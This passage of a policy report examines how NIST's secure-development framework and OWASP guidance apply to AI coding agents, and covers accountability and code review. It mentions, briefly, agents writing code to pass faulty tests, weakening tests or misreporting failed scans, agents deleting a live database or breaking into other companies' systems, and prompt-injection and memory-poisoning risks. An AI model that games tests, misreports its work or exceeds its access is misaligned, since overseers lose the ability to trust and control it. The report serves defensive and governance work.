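Most of PW.5 is about the code itself. Programs should check their inputs, avoid unsafe functions and handle errors properly, whether a person or an agent writes them. Some examples are aimed at the programmer, such as development tools that teach secure habits during coding. These tools can also suit an agent well, because the company can feed a tool's warning back into the agent's prompt and have it try again.

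Self-review is less reliable because a model that did not treat ownership as important when writing code may not do so when rereading it. NIST already says that a developer's own review should supplement other checks, not replace them, and that condition matters more for agents.

The draft also suggests formal methods for high-risk code. These use mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, so nobody has to trust the author. They would help here only if the specification included the rule that customers may download only their own backups. A correct proof that the button always returns the requested file would not stop it from exposing other people's data.

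PW.7 defines code review as done by people and code analysis as done by tools, and lets the organisation choose either or both. A company can therefore follow this task without anyone reading the agent's code. That would be risky with the backup button. Scanners are good at finding known patterns, such as an unsafe function, but to detect a missing ownership check, a tool has to determine which customers should see which files. An engineer who knows the product has a better chance of noticing the flaw, but may still miss it.

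In the guide, NIST again goes further. It wants people to monitor and validate AI-generated content, and wants AI-assisted work to get review "comparable to that of human modifications". This is a reasonable minimum, but its value depends on how carefully the company already reviewed human changes. If engineers used to approve each other's changes after a quick look, an agent's changes will get only a quick look too. The agent may also produce far more changes than the people it works alongside, and the company would then need more reviewers to maintain the same standard.

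Testing, under PW.8, carries over well because it examines what the program does. A tester who logs in as one customer and requests another's backup would find the flaw within a minute. The agent's own tests missed it because each one requested the test customer's own backup. In Vaid's experiments, some agents also wrote code just to get past a faulty test. The company should therefore have someone other than the agent design the security tests, and should not let the agent edit them. NIST also suggests adding a test for every vulnerability already reported, which is especially useful because these tests can catch an old flaw that an agent reintroduces while rewriting the code around it.

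The draft's new practice on updates, PS.4, would limit the damage if all these checks failed. It recommends releasing an update to a small group first and having a reliable way to reverse it. If the company gave the button to 1% of its customers for a week, fewer people could find the flaw by changing a number.

### Finding the root cause

Suppose a customer reports the flaw and the company fixes it. Under RV.3, the company should then find the root cause, look for patterns, search for similar flaws and change its process. A human programmer might have left out the check because of a missed training session, but when an agent leaves it out, the company probably cannot inspect the model's training to learn why. It can still find causes within its control. For example, the instructions may not have mentioned ownership, or the engineer may have approved 40 changes that afternoon.

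NIST suggests recording the lesson from a flaw in a wiki that developers can search. A programmer may remember the incident without looking it up, but an agent running on a fixed model will not, unless somebody puts the lesson into its instructions or gives it access to the wiki. Another of NIST's examples, adding a tool that automatically detects the same flaw in future, works better because it would catch the mistake even after the company switched to a different model.

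Searching for similar flaws matters more when an agent wrote the code. If the same agent built the pages for downloading invoices and support messages, it may have left out the ownership check there too. A company that recorded which agent and model wrote each change can check that agent's changes first, but one that attributed everything to its engineers' accounts may have to search the whole program.

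### When the agent is the software

The SSDF is meant to reduce vulnerabilities in released software. NIST defines vulnerabilities broadly, including weaknesses from configuration settings and "incorrect trust assumptions" as well as coding mistakes. Many, but not all, agent failures fit this definition.

| Harm | Is there a security flaw? | Practice that could help |
|---|---|---|
| An agent obeys a hidden instruction in a file | Yes, the agent trusts text it should not | PW.1 on risk modelling, PW.5 on checking inputs |
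| Replit's agent deletes a live database | Yes, it had access it did not need | PO.5 on separate environments, PW.9 on safe default settings |
| An assistant removes a gym-goer from a waiting list | Probably, in the gym's booking system | PW.1 and PW.8, for the maker of that system |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, in several companies' systems | PO.5, for OpenAI's test environment |
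| An agent that needs to delete files deletes the wrong ones | Not necessarily | PO.1, if the company writes a requirement about it |
| An agent publishes a smear piece about a developer | Not necessarily | None directly |

The SSDF helps least when an agent, such as the hosting company's clean-up agent, needs the permissions it has but picks the wrong folder. There would then be no vulnerability to report under the RV practices.

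A defender of the SSDF could answer that the company should have made safe deletion a requirement. Under PO.1, organisations set security requirements for their software, and one of these could be that the agent must keep copies of deleted items for 30 days. The practices on design and testing would then apply to that rule. This is a good answer for harms that somebody has thought of, but the company has to come up with the rule itself, and a list of practices for avoiding vulnerabilities is unlikely to prompt it to consider whether an agent might insult a stranger.

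The Hugging Face intrusion shows a different limit. PO.5's advice to restrict internet access and monitor activity would have been useful at OpenAI, but the practice is meant to protect a development environment and the software in it from threats. OpenAI also needed to protect other companies from what was inside the environment. The same barrier can do both, but a company that considers only the first purpose may relax it when the environment holds nothing valuable, even if it contains an agent that is good at hacking.

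NIST has since addressed this kind of event separately, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written jointly with NSA and CISA. It defines a type of incident in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and in doing so compromises the operator's controls. An event can meet this definition even if the agent's software has no vulnerability.

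### What SP 800-218A adds for AI models

NIST extended the SSDF to AI models in July 2024 with SP 800-218A. This is a Community Profile, which NIST describes as a set of SSDF practices and tasks enhanced for a particular use. It is for companies that train models, companies that build them into other software, and their customers.

The profile adds tasks for protecting training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering. It recommends that developers record where training data came from and check it for signs of poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples. It also recommends including adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool the model) in training and testing. For software that uses a model, it recommends logging and checking the model's inputs and outputs, which is relevant to prompt injection.

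Another added task is to continuously monitor how software behaves in development environments. Following it carefully would have given OpenAI a reason to apply its monitors to the hacking tests.

The profile covers developing models and integrating them into other software, but not deploying and operating AI systems. It could help the hosting company decide how its clean-up agent should handle text from customers' files, but would help much less in deciding which folders the agent may open on a given night or who must approve a deletion. SP 1800-44 does not fill this gap, because it is about using AI to develop software.

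The profile also mostly treats a model as something valuable that attackers want to steal or corrupt. That was a sensible priority in 2024 and is still necessary. But even perfect protection of the weights would not stop the model itself from deleting a customer's files.

### Whether to reinterpret the SSDF or revise it

The main argument for leaving the SSDF unchanged is that NIST specifies outcomes and lets organisations choose the methods. Booth and colleagues say it can apply to any type of software development, regardless of technology. On this view, a company can replace the examples that mention people with other examples that achieve the same result. For instance, PO.2 aims to prepare everyone involved in development for their role, which a company could do by testing its agent and training the staff who supervise it.

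The SSDF's narrow scope is also deliberate. Booth and colleagues explain that developers can adopt it to support an organisation's day-to-day security, which NIST covers in its Cybersecurity Framework. An agent's permissions while it runs might belong in that framework. A single document covering every harm an agent could do would be long, and most software companies would need little of it.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, and Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, have called for a revision of the SSDF. Sonar has a commercial interest, since stricter expectations about checking code could bring it customers. The case for revision is still good, because the flexibility that keeps the SSDF relevant also makes a claim to follow it less informative.

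Suppose two suppliers both tell a bank that they follow the SSDF. At one, an engineer reads every change an agent makes and a named executive approves each release. At the other, one agent writes the code, a second analyses it and a third releases it. The second supplier could point out that PW.7 allows automated analysis and that the SSDF's examples are optional. Without asking more questions, the bank would not know that only the first supplier has people review changes and approve releases, a difference that will matter after an accident.

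A Community Profile for coding agents may be a better remedy than rewriting the main framework, because it would be easier to replace. NIST took almost four years to get from version 1.1 to a draft of 1.2, and detailed rules for coding agents could be out of date before the next version. NIST has already used the profile format for AI models, and in April 2026 it was inviting outside organisations to submit their own profiles, though it did not know of any. A profile for coding agents could require a separate account for each agent, tests that the agent cannot change, a record of which model made each change, and a person who authorises each release. The bank could then ask its suppliers whether they follow the profile.

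Contracts can already divide some of the responsibility between a customer and its supplier. Booth and colleagues advise organisations that rely on outside services to agree with each provider who is responsible for each practice and how the provider will attest to its part. Their examples are cloud services, but the advice also suits a coding agent that runs on a supplier's servers. For instance, the customer could require notice before the supplier changes the model, so that it can repeat its security tests. A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get such a term.

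### What federal suppliers signed

Until January 2026, the SSDF had more force for companies that sold software to the US government. An executive order in 2021 led the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to require federal agencies to collect attestations from their suppliers, which are signed statements that the producer followed certain secure-development practices. In March 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a standard attestation form based on part of the SSDF. The company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign it.

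The signer made four main statements:

1. The company developed and built the software in secure environments, with measures such as separation, monitoring and multi-factor authentication.
2. It made a good-faith effort to keep its source-code supply chain trustworthy, using automated tools or comparable processes.
3. It maintained provenance for its own code and for third-party components, as far as feasible.
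4. It checked for vulnerabilities before release and on a continuing basis, and had a process for dealing with those it found or that others reported.

None of these is about who or what wrote the code, so the hosting company's chief executive could sign the form truthfully even if agents had written the whole program and no engineer had read it. The form identified a person who answered for the company's process, which is useful when nobody can explain an agent's choice. But the signature did not guarantee that the software was free of flaws or give an injured customer a right to compensation.

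Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Under the False Claims Act, the government can also recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. The act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government need not prove intent to defraud. Employees who report a false claim can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

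In July 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. The government alleged that Illumina had sold agencies systems with security weaknesses while falsely saying that their software met cybersecurity standards. The case did not involve the attestation form, and the settlement did not establish that the allegations were true. The government contended that such claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. A supplier that signs an inaccurate statement can therefore face a claim under the Act before an agent's code has harmed anyone.

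Agents create a new way for such a statement to be false. Suppose the hosting company has an agent run a security scan before each release and write up the result. The scanner crashes, but the agent reports that the software passed. If the chief executive had no reason to doubt the report, she probably lacks the knowledge that either law requires. If her engineers had warned her that the agent sometimes invents results, signing the statement could be reckless. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the scanner's own output where the agent cannot edit it and comparing it with the agent's report. The SSDF also recommends that organisations configure their tools to produce evidence and protect that evidence from alteration.

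OMB ended the general requirement on 23 January 2026. In memorandum M-26-05, it withdrew the earlier instructions and criticised them for putting compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on its own risk assessment. It may still use the standard form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide a software bill of materials on request. The laws on false statements still apply to anything a supplier signs.

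The change means covered suppliers no longer all have to provide a signature, so an agency that doesn't ask for one may have no named executive to question after an incident. It also frees agencies from a form poorly suited to AI agents. An agency buying software written by agents could instead ask for a signed statement of whether a person authorises each release, which changes agents made, and who designed the tests.

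## OWASP guidance applied to agents

The SSDF leaves each organisation to choose its own coding rules and security tests, and many companies take theirs from OWASP. Most of OWASP's guidance is older than AI agents, but since 2025 OWASP has also published guidance specifically about them.

### Four kinds of document

A Top 10 list ranks the most serious security risks for one type of software. OWASP published its first, for web applications, in 2003, and now has separate lists for applications built on language models and for agents. The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is a much longer list of requirements that a tester can check one at a time. Companies use the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) to score how they build software, from staff training to incident handling. Each cheat sheet gives developers practical advice on one topic, such as storing passwords.

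| Document | Main readers | Does it make anyone answerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 lists | Developers and security teams; for agents, also decision-makers | No |
| ASVS | Developers, testers and buyers | No |
| SAMM | Whoever runs the company's security programme | It gives people roles, but not the blame for a flaw |
| Cheat sheets | Developers | Usually not, but the one on AI coding does |

Requirements for finished software apply whether an agent or an engineer wrote it. The ASVS requires applications to let users reach only the data they have permission to see. The backup button that let the hosting company's customers open one another's files would fail this requirement.

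The flaw is a case of broken access control, the top risk on OWASP's current web list, and people make this mistake often. In Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026), Tanya Janca, who helped write the list, mentions a tester who has found broken authorisation in every API she has examined. AI makes such mistakes too. For SoftwareMill's *Vibe coding against OWASP Top 10 2025*, an AI built a small web application with logins and an administrator's page, and the first version had problems in most of the list's categories.

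SAMM is harder to apply because much of it concerns what people know and how they work together. A design review, for instance, depends on someone explaining why a system works as it does. If an agent built a feature from a one-line request, there may be no design to explain, so reviewers can examine only the result.

### One requirement: changing an agent's keys

OWASP has extended the ASVS approach to AI in the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). Version 1.0 has 191 requirements at three levels of strictness, organized into 12 chapters, including one on agents. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) lists agent permissions and human oversight among the subjects AISVS adds.

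Requirement C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Rotating a credential means issuing a new key and cancelling the old one. Suppose the hosting company's written schedule says that its clean-up agent gets a new key every 30 days. A tester could check this in four steps:

1. Ask for the schedule and a list of every credential the agent uses.
2. Compare the schedule with the dates on which the system issued the keys, such as 1 September, 1 October and 31 October.
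3. Try the September key and confirm that the server refuses it.
4. Search for credentials missing from the list, such as a permanent password in an old script.

A company that passes gains some protection, because a key stolen in September is useless by November. Changing keys also helps an investigator, who can date any action taken with a particular key to within a month. But the wording sets no maximum time between changes, so a company that changed its keys every ten years could arguably comply. New keys also don't prevent an agent's mistakes, such as a clean-up agent deleting the wrong archive.

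The requirement doesn't identify who has to keep the schedule. OWASP left this out deliberately. It describes the AISVS as "not a governance framework" and leaves governance to others, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. According to the standard's *Preface*, every requirement must be objectively checkable. That is a good rule, but it doesn't explain the omission, since an auditor can check whether the schedule has a named owner as easily as whether it exists.

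### One activity: appointing a security champion

Aikido, a security vendor, notes that OWASP recommends SAMM for measuring the maturity of a security programme, and that a company need not meet every requirement. One of SAMM's basic activities is to appoint a security champion in each development team. The champion is an ordinary team member who gets extra training, briefs colleagues and liaises with the security staff. A company scores the activity by the share of its teams that have a champion.

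Suppose the hosting company's website team once had eight programmers, one of them the champion, and now has two engineers who direct a dozen coding agents. One of the engineers is the champion, so the company still gets full marks, but her job has changed a good deal. Programmers used to come to her with doubts about a piece of code, and she could tell from their questions who needed help. An agent raises doubts only if its instructions or training lead it to, and the team may be producing several times as much code for her to worry about.

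SAMM's security champion activity is still worth keeping if the company redefines it. The champion could be responsible for the agents' standing instructions, receive alerts when an agent behaves unusually, and have the authority to pause it. The company should also measure how much code each champion covers, which the SAMM score leaves out.

An agent could answer security questions well, perhaps better than a busy engineer, but it should not be the security champion, for the same reason that it should not own code. Even a human champion is an adviser and is not accountable under SAMM for a flaw that the team ships.

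### Ten risks for agents

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced OWASP's list for agents on 9 December 2025. More than 100 people worked on the list, and its expert review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

| Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Somebody's planted text changes what the agent is trying to do |
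| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other component that the agent loads is malicious or altered |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code during a task |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory affects its later work |
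| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody forges or alters messages between agents |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through a chain of agents |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent sounds convincing |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose |

Most of these risks involve an attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides, allows for cascades that start with an accidental fault and for agents whose behaviour drifts, but it usually describes someone manipulating the agent. The case of the clean-up agent that deleted an archive doesn't fit the list well, because there was no attacker.

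"Excessive agency", an entry in OWASP's separate list for language-model applications, fits that case better. It covers systems with more tools, permissions or freedom than their job requires. In September OWASP (2026) released a new edition of that list, based on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury, whose company sells security for agents, said this was the risk on which expert opinion and the incident data matched most clearly.

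In its agentic list, OWASP recommends a principle it calls least agency, which Aikido summarises as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency extends the older principle of least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, by also limiting what the agent may decide alone. For example, the hosting company could let its agent find unused folders but have an engineer decide whether to delete them.

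### Authority that passes from agent to agent

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's summary of the entry on identity and privilege, traces the problem to login systems designed for people. An agent without its own identity works in an "attribution gap", where nobody can properly limit its authority or distinguish its actions from those of the person whose account it uses.

Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful key to a company's code repositories. During a handover, the key reaches a second agent that was supposed to have few permissions. Someone who can send requests to the second agent could then have it publish or delete private code. The repository's log would show a valid key, and the engineer who gave that key to the first agent might never have heard of the second.

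PointGuard AI lists several defences, some of which its own products provide. It recommends that each credential cover one task and expire soon afterwards, and that the system check permission for every action, since permission can change during a long job. For example, if an engineer starts an agent at nine and leaves the project at noon, the agent should lose her access when she leaves. PointGuard AI also recommends a signed statement of what the agent is meant to do, which would help an investigator tell whether the agent followed a bad instruction or departed from a good one.

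### Approval on an agent's word

The entry on human trust deals most directly with accountability. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* describes an agent that persuades a person to take the final step, so the audit record contains the person's action but no sign of the agent's influence.

In Sotiropoulos's example, somebody corrupts an AI assistant's memory, and the assistant wrongly tells a finance worker that a supplier's payment meets company policy. The worker approves the payment, which is fraudulent. Her name is on the approval, but the assistant may not be named anywhere, so a manager who reads only that record would conclude that she had been careless.

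The recommended defences include asking for explicit confirmation of sensitive actions, making high-impact requests look different on screen, and recording where the agent's information came from. Another confirmation box would have done little to protect the finance worker, who had already confirmed the payment. Storing the agent's recommendation with the approval in a log nobody can alter matters more for accountability. An investigator could then see the recommendation she approved and ask who was responsible for the agent memory that misled her.

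### Agents outside their mandate

Sotiropoulos illustrates the last risk, rogue agents, with the Replit deletion. The slides describe the deleted production database as Replit's, but it belonged to Jason Lemkin.

How an incident is categorised affects who seems responsible. Calling the Replit agent rogue draws attention to its strange behaviour, while classifying the same event as excessive agency raises the question of who let a coding agent change live data. A company that classifies an incident under "rogue agents" should therefore check whether an ordinary permissions mistake also explains it.

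Sotiropoulos advises companies to treat odd behaviour by an agent like an insider threat. They should watch for unexpected tool use and new communication partners, limit how fast an agent can act, and keep agents apart so that one failure does not spread. The comparison is useful for detection, since banks already look for employees who open accounts they have no reason to see. It is less useful after harm has occurred, because an employer can dismiss or sue a dishonest employee, but switching off an agent does not establish who should have limited its access.

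Some of these controls need support from the software around the agent. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which OWASP took over from a donor in September, describes how agent platforms can provide points where a company's own rules take effect while the agent is running. On a platform that supported the standard, Lemkin could in principle have enforced his code freeze with a rule that blocked every change to the database. He would still have depended on Replit to adopt the standard and on somebody to write the rule correctly.

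### What a developer who runs an agent should do

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* is for developers whose agents run commands, install packages and change files. It notes that many of these developers let the agent act with all of their permissions and without asking first.

The engineer who asked for the backup button would first confine the agent to an isolated environment, give it short-lived credentials for this task, and keep it away from live systems. She would treat bug reports and web pages the agent reads as possible sources of prompt injection. Before installing the compression package, she would confirm that it exists and check its age, download count and maintainers. AI tools sometimes invent package names, and attackers publish malicious packages under those names.

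When the agent finished, she would read every file it had changed, rather than its summary. Agents routinely change files they weren't asked to touch, and OWASP says the most common failure in reviewing their work is missing these changes. She would also check whether the agent had deleted or weakened any tests. OWASP wants developers to hand-write authorisation tests, the kind the backup button lacked.

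Unlike OWASP's lists and standards, the cheat sheet states who is accountable if an AI-generated change turns out to be insecure: "The developer who approved the code is accountable." Every AI-generated change needs a human owner and explicit approval from a developer who has understood it. The company should record who approved the change and which tool and model version produced it.

This guidance is clear and stops a developer from blaming the tool, but it covers the code an agent delivers better than what the agent does while writing it. If the agent wiped a live database while adding the button, there might be no code for anyone to approve. Following the advice on isolation would probably have prevented the loss, but the cheat sheet does not settle whether the engineer or the administrator who set up her machine should be held accountable for ignoring it.

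The rule also places responsibility on the person nearest the code. Even Janca, a security trainer who reads code for a living, ran out of time to check all 80 teaching examples that she had an AI convert into another programming language. In front of a client, she found that the AI had removed her error handling, so that one example displayed internal details on the screen, and she apologised for it as her own work. An employee whose manager has doubled the number of changes due by Friday has less control over how much gets checked, but the cheat sheet does not assign that manager any responsibility.

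The rule also does not determine who compensates an injured customer. The developer may answer to her employer for approving the button, but the customer would normally claim against the hosting company.

### Criticism and OWASP's replies

OX Security, a vendor, objects that the 2025 web list rests mainly on vulnerabilities discovered between 2021 and 2024, before agents wrote much code. OWASP project leader Brian Glas partly accepts the point in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, saying that a purely data-driven list would reflect only the past. OWASP therefore combined data on nearly 3 million applications with a survey of 221 security experts.

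Janca wanted to add AI-written code to the OWASP Top 10, but her colleagues replied that nothing in their data supported this. They compromised by adding "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code" as an extra item outside the ten and stating openly that they lacked data for it. Her colleagues had reason to be nervous because, by Janca's account, OWASP had to redo the list in 2017 and remove a team member after one entry recommended a solution that closely matched his new product.

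The missing data also matters for accountability. Most of OWASP's records come from testing firms and makers of scanning tools, and they show that a flaw exists but not how it got there. Janca would prefer companies' own incident reports, which could show whether a developer, an AI assistant or an outside package introduced the flaw. Few companies write such reports, and fewer share them. The agentic list has a similar weakness, since its launch post names a real incident for six of the ten risks but none for identity and privilege or for human trust.

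Different volunteers maintain the OWASP documents, so the documents can become inconsistent. The AI coding cheat sheet, for example, describes 2026 tools but maps its advice to the categories in OWASP's 2021 list of web application risks.

### When a control fails

When the agent is itself the product, OWASP comes closest to naming who is accountable in a June report on governance. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, the report warns that organisations lose control over how much damage an agent can do if they don't know which credentials it has, which tools it can use and who can shut it down. Whoever can shut an agent down is a natural person to question after an accident, although someone else may have decided to give it dangerous access.

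The OWASP lists can still affect who is held liable in court, because they make it harder to call a harm unforeseeable. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, guidance for organisations that deploy agents, cites both the agentic Top 10 and the entry on excessive agency. A deployer that gave an agent far more access than it needed would struggle to argue that the danger was unknown in the industry. So would the model's developer, if it had cited the same list to its customers.

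A company can supply the missing names itself by recording, for each AISVS requirement it adopts, who keeps the control working, who may grant an exception and who must explain a failure. OWASP suggests using the standard in procurement, so a buyer could ask its supplier for the same three names. At the hosting company, the record would have included the person who decided that the clean-up agent could delete folders without keeping a copy.

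## Human review and sign-off: what a named approver can still control

Most guidance on coding agents relies on a person who reviews the work and is responsible for it. NIST calls for people to authorise releases, and OWASP makes the developer who approves an AI-generated change accountable for it. Sign-off gives an injured customer or a regulator somebody to question. But it prevents harm only if the approver can notice the problem and stop it, and blaming the approver is fair only under the same conditions.

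### What an approver needs

Suppose an engineer called Marta approved the hosting company's backup button, which let customers download one another's files. It was one of 40 changes she approved over four hours that afternoon, so she had an average of six minutes to work out what each change was for and review it.

To catch the flaw, Marta needed both more time and an understanding of the product. The flaw was a missing check, so a new engineer could have read every line without finding a mistake. Marta also needed to know what the company had asked the agent to do, which files it had changed and what its tests covered. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for this information, because an agent that overlooked ownership is unlikely to mention it.

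Marta also needed the power to refuse changes. If they went live automatically after an hour, or her manager complained whenever she sent one back, she had no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI system, found that restricting overseers' choices can make the results safer and more accurate but weakens the grounds for holding them morally responsible. In this study, performance improved only when people had no meaningful choice left. A company may have good reason to let a tool block dangerous changes whatever Marta thinks, but it should not then record the outcome as her decision.

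### How many changes a team can review

Of these conditions, time is the easiest to calculate:

minutes per change = 60 × reviewers × weekly review hours each ÷ changes per week

Say Marta's team has five reviewers who can each spend eight hours a week on reviews, or 40 hours in total, and a careful review takes 20 minutes.

| Changes per week | Hours needed for careful reviews | Minutes per change if the team reviews everything in 40 hours | Changes left unreviewed if each review takes 20 minutes |
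|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 24 | 0 |
| 200 | 67 | 12 | 80 |
| 300 | 100 | 8 | 180 |

The team has time to spare at 100 changes. When agents triple the volume, the team needs 13 reviewers instead of five, or each of the five has to spend half of a 40-hour week reading code. The shortage is worse if the changes also get longer, since reviewing 300 changes at 30 minutes each would take 150 hours.

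The team could instead concentrate on the riskiest changes. If 60 of the 300 affect logins, payments or customers' files, spending 20 minutes on each of those would take 20 hours and leave five minutes for each of the other 240. The backup button would get a 20-minute review if somebody had classified it correctly. Classifying changes by a fixed rule, based on which parts of the program they touch, is safer than relying on the coding agent's classification.

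Five minutes is too short for an approval to mean much. For low-risk changes, the company would do better to rely openly on automated checks and name the manager who chose that policy than to collect signatures from engineers who had no time to read the changes.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business-software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a public target for engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the program.

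The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for other trends by comparing them with developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. They attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, so its cause is unclear. The company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so the gain may be larger than most firms would see.

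Company-wide, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Applying the reported shares to that growth gives a rough estimate of what happened to every 100 changes the company used to make.

| What the change received | Early 2025, out of 100 | End of the study, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
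| Human approval without a comment | About 50 | About 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| An automated review, with or without a human one | 19 | 260 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the company has no record of which ones did.

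When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The larger problem was the total volume of changes, which meant that all of them got less review.

The target also affected reviewers' power to refuse a change, because the company measured success in merged changes and each rejection made a colleague's figures worse. He and colleagues recommend that any target for output be accompanied by targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly.

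*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in 2,135 open-source AI repositories, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents explain only part of the difference.

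### What a steady reversion rate leaves out

The software firm's code did not obviously get worse. Reverts, which undo a merged change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40%, but output rose by 80%. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, the author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

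The reversion rate is much weaker evidence about security. A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. The backup button worked for every honest customer, so it might have run for months before anyone altered a number in the web address. The company would then probably have added the missing check and kept the button, so the flaw would never have appeared in the reversion rate. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

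*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) summarises several studies that found many flaws in AI-written code. In one, about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks had exploitable vulnerabilities. In another, at least 62% of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models were vulnerable. A controlled experiment found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Most of this work predates current agents, and some of it deliberately used tasks that invite mistakes, so the percentages do not describe the code that companies release today.

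Vendors' figures need even more caution. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, reported in 2025 that 45% of the AI-written samples in its tests contained a security flaw. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reported about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-assisted pull requests as in human ones. Both companies profit when customers worry about AI-written code, and neither figure measures how many flaws survive review. Independent research is mixed. He et al. cite one study in which agents' code needed more changes later, and an experiment in which developers had no extra trouble building on AI-assisted code.

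Human reviewers miss a lot too, even in code that people wrote. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. In a 2022 experiment with 150 developers, Larissa Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to look for security problems made them about eight times as likely to find one. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement. The hosting company could therefore easily have improved its chances of catching the problem by telling Marta that the button handled customers' files and asking her to check who could open them, though she would still have needed more than six minutes.

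### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers don't get tired after 40 changes, and they can be very good at finding flaws. Ghanem reports that in a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities. They produced accepted repairs for 68% of those and found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software.

The findings of AI code-review tools create work for people, at least at first. Late bug fixes have surged in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, attributed this to AI tools reviewing code rather than writing it. By November, a developer responsible for one part of the kernel said fixes were arriving faster than new reports,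 according to Torvalds (2026) in *Linux 7.4-rc2*. Torvalds thought most other parts had not reached that point.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments with a person involved, and between 13% and 23% let it comment autonomously. The results do not show that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing more code. Interviews suggested that overloaded teams turn to AI reviewers, so a correlation between AI review and overload would not mean that the tools cause the overload.

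An AI reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code, particularly if both run on the same model. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this:

ρ = share of the author's own flaws that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted flaws that it misses

Suppose the hosting company plants 100 flaws in its code and its AI reviewer misses 20. The company then looks at 100 flaws that its coding agent made, and finds that the reviewer missed 50. The ratio of the second miss rate to the first is 2.5, so a manager who relied on the first test would have greatly underestimated how many of the agent's flaws get through. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer misses the agent's flaws as often as the planted ones.

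Ghanem cites research in which language models tend to make the same mistakes and favour their own output, but nobody has yet measured these effects across writing, defending and testing software together. People share blind spots too. In a classic experiment, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

Mixing different kinds of checks should help. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel developers run several leading models on each patch to weed out invented findings. That deals with false alarms, but different companies' models may have learned from much of the same public code and could all miss the same flaw. A scanner with fixed rules, or a test written by a person, is less likely to miss it too.

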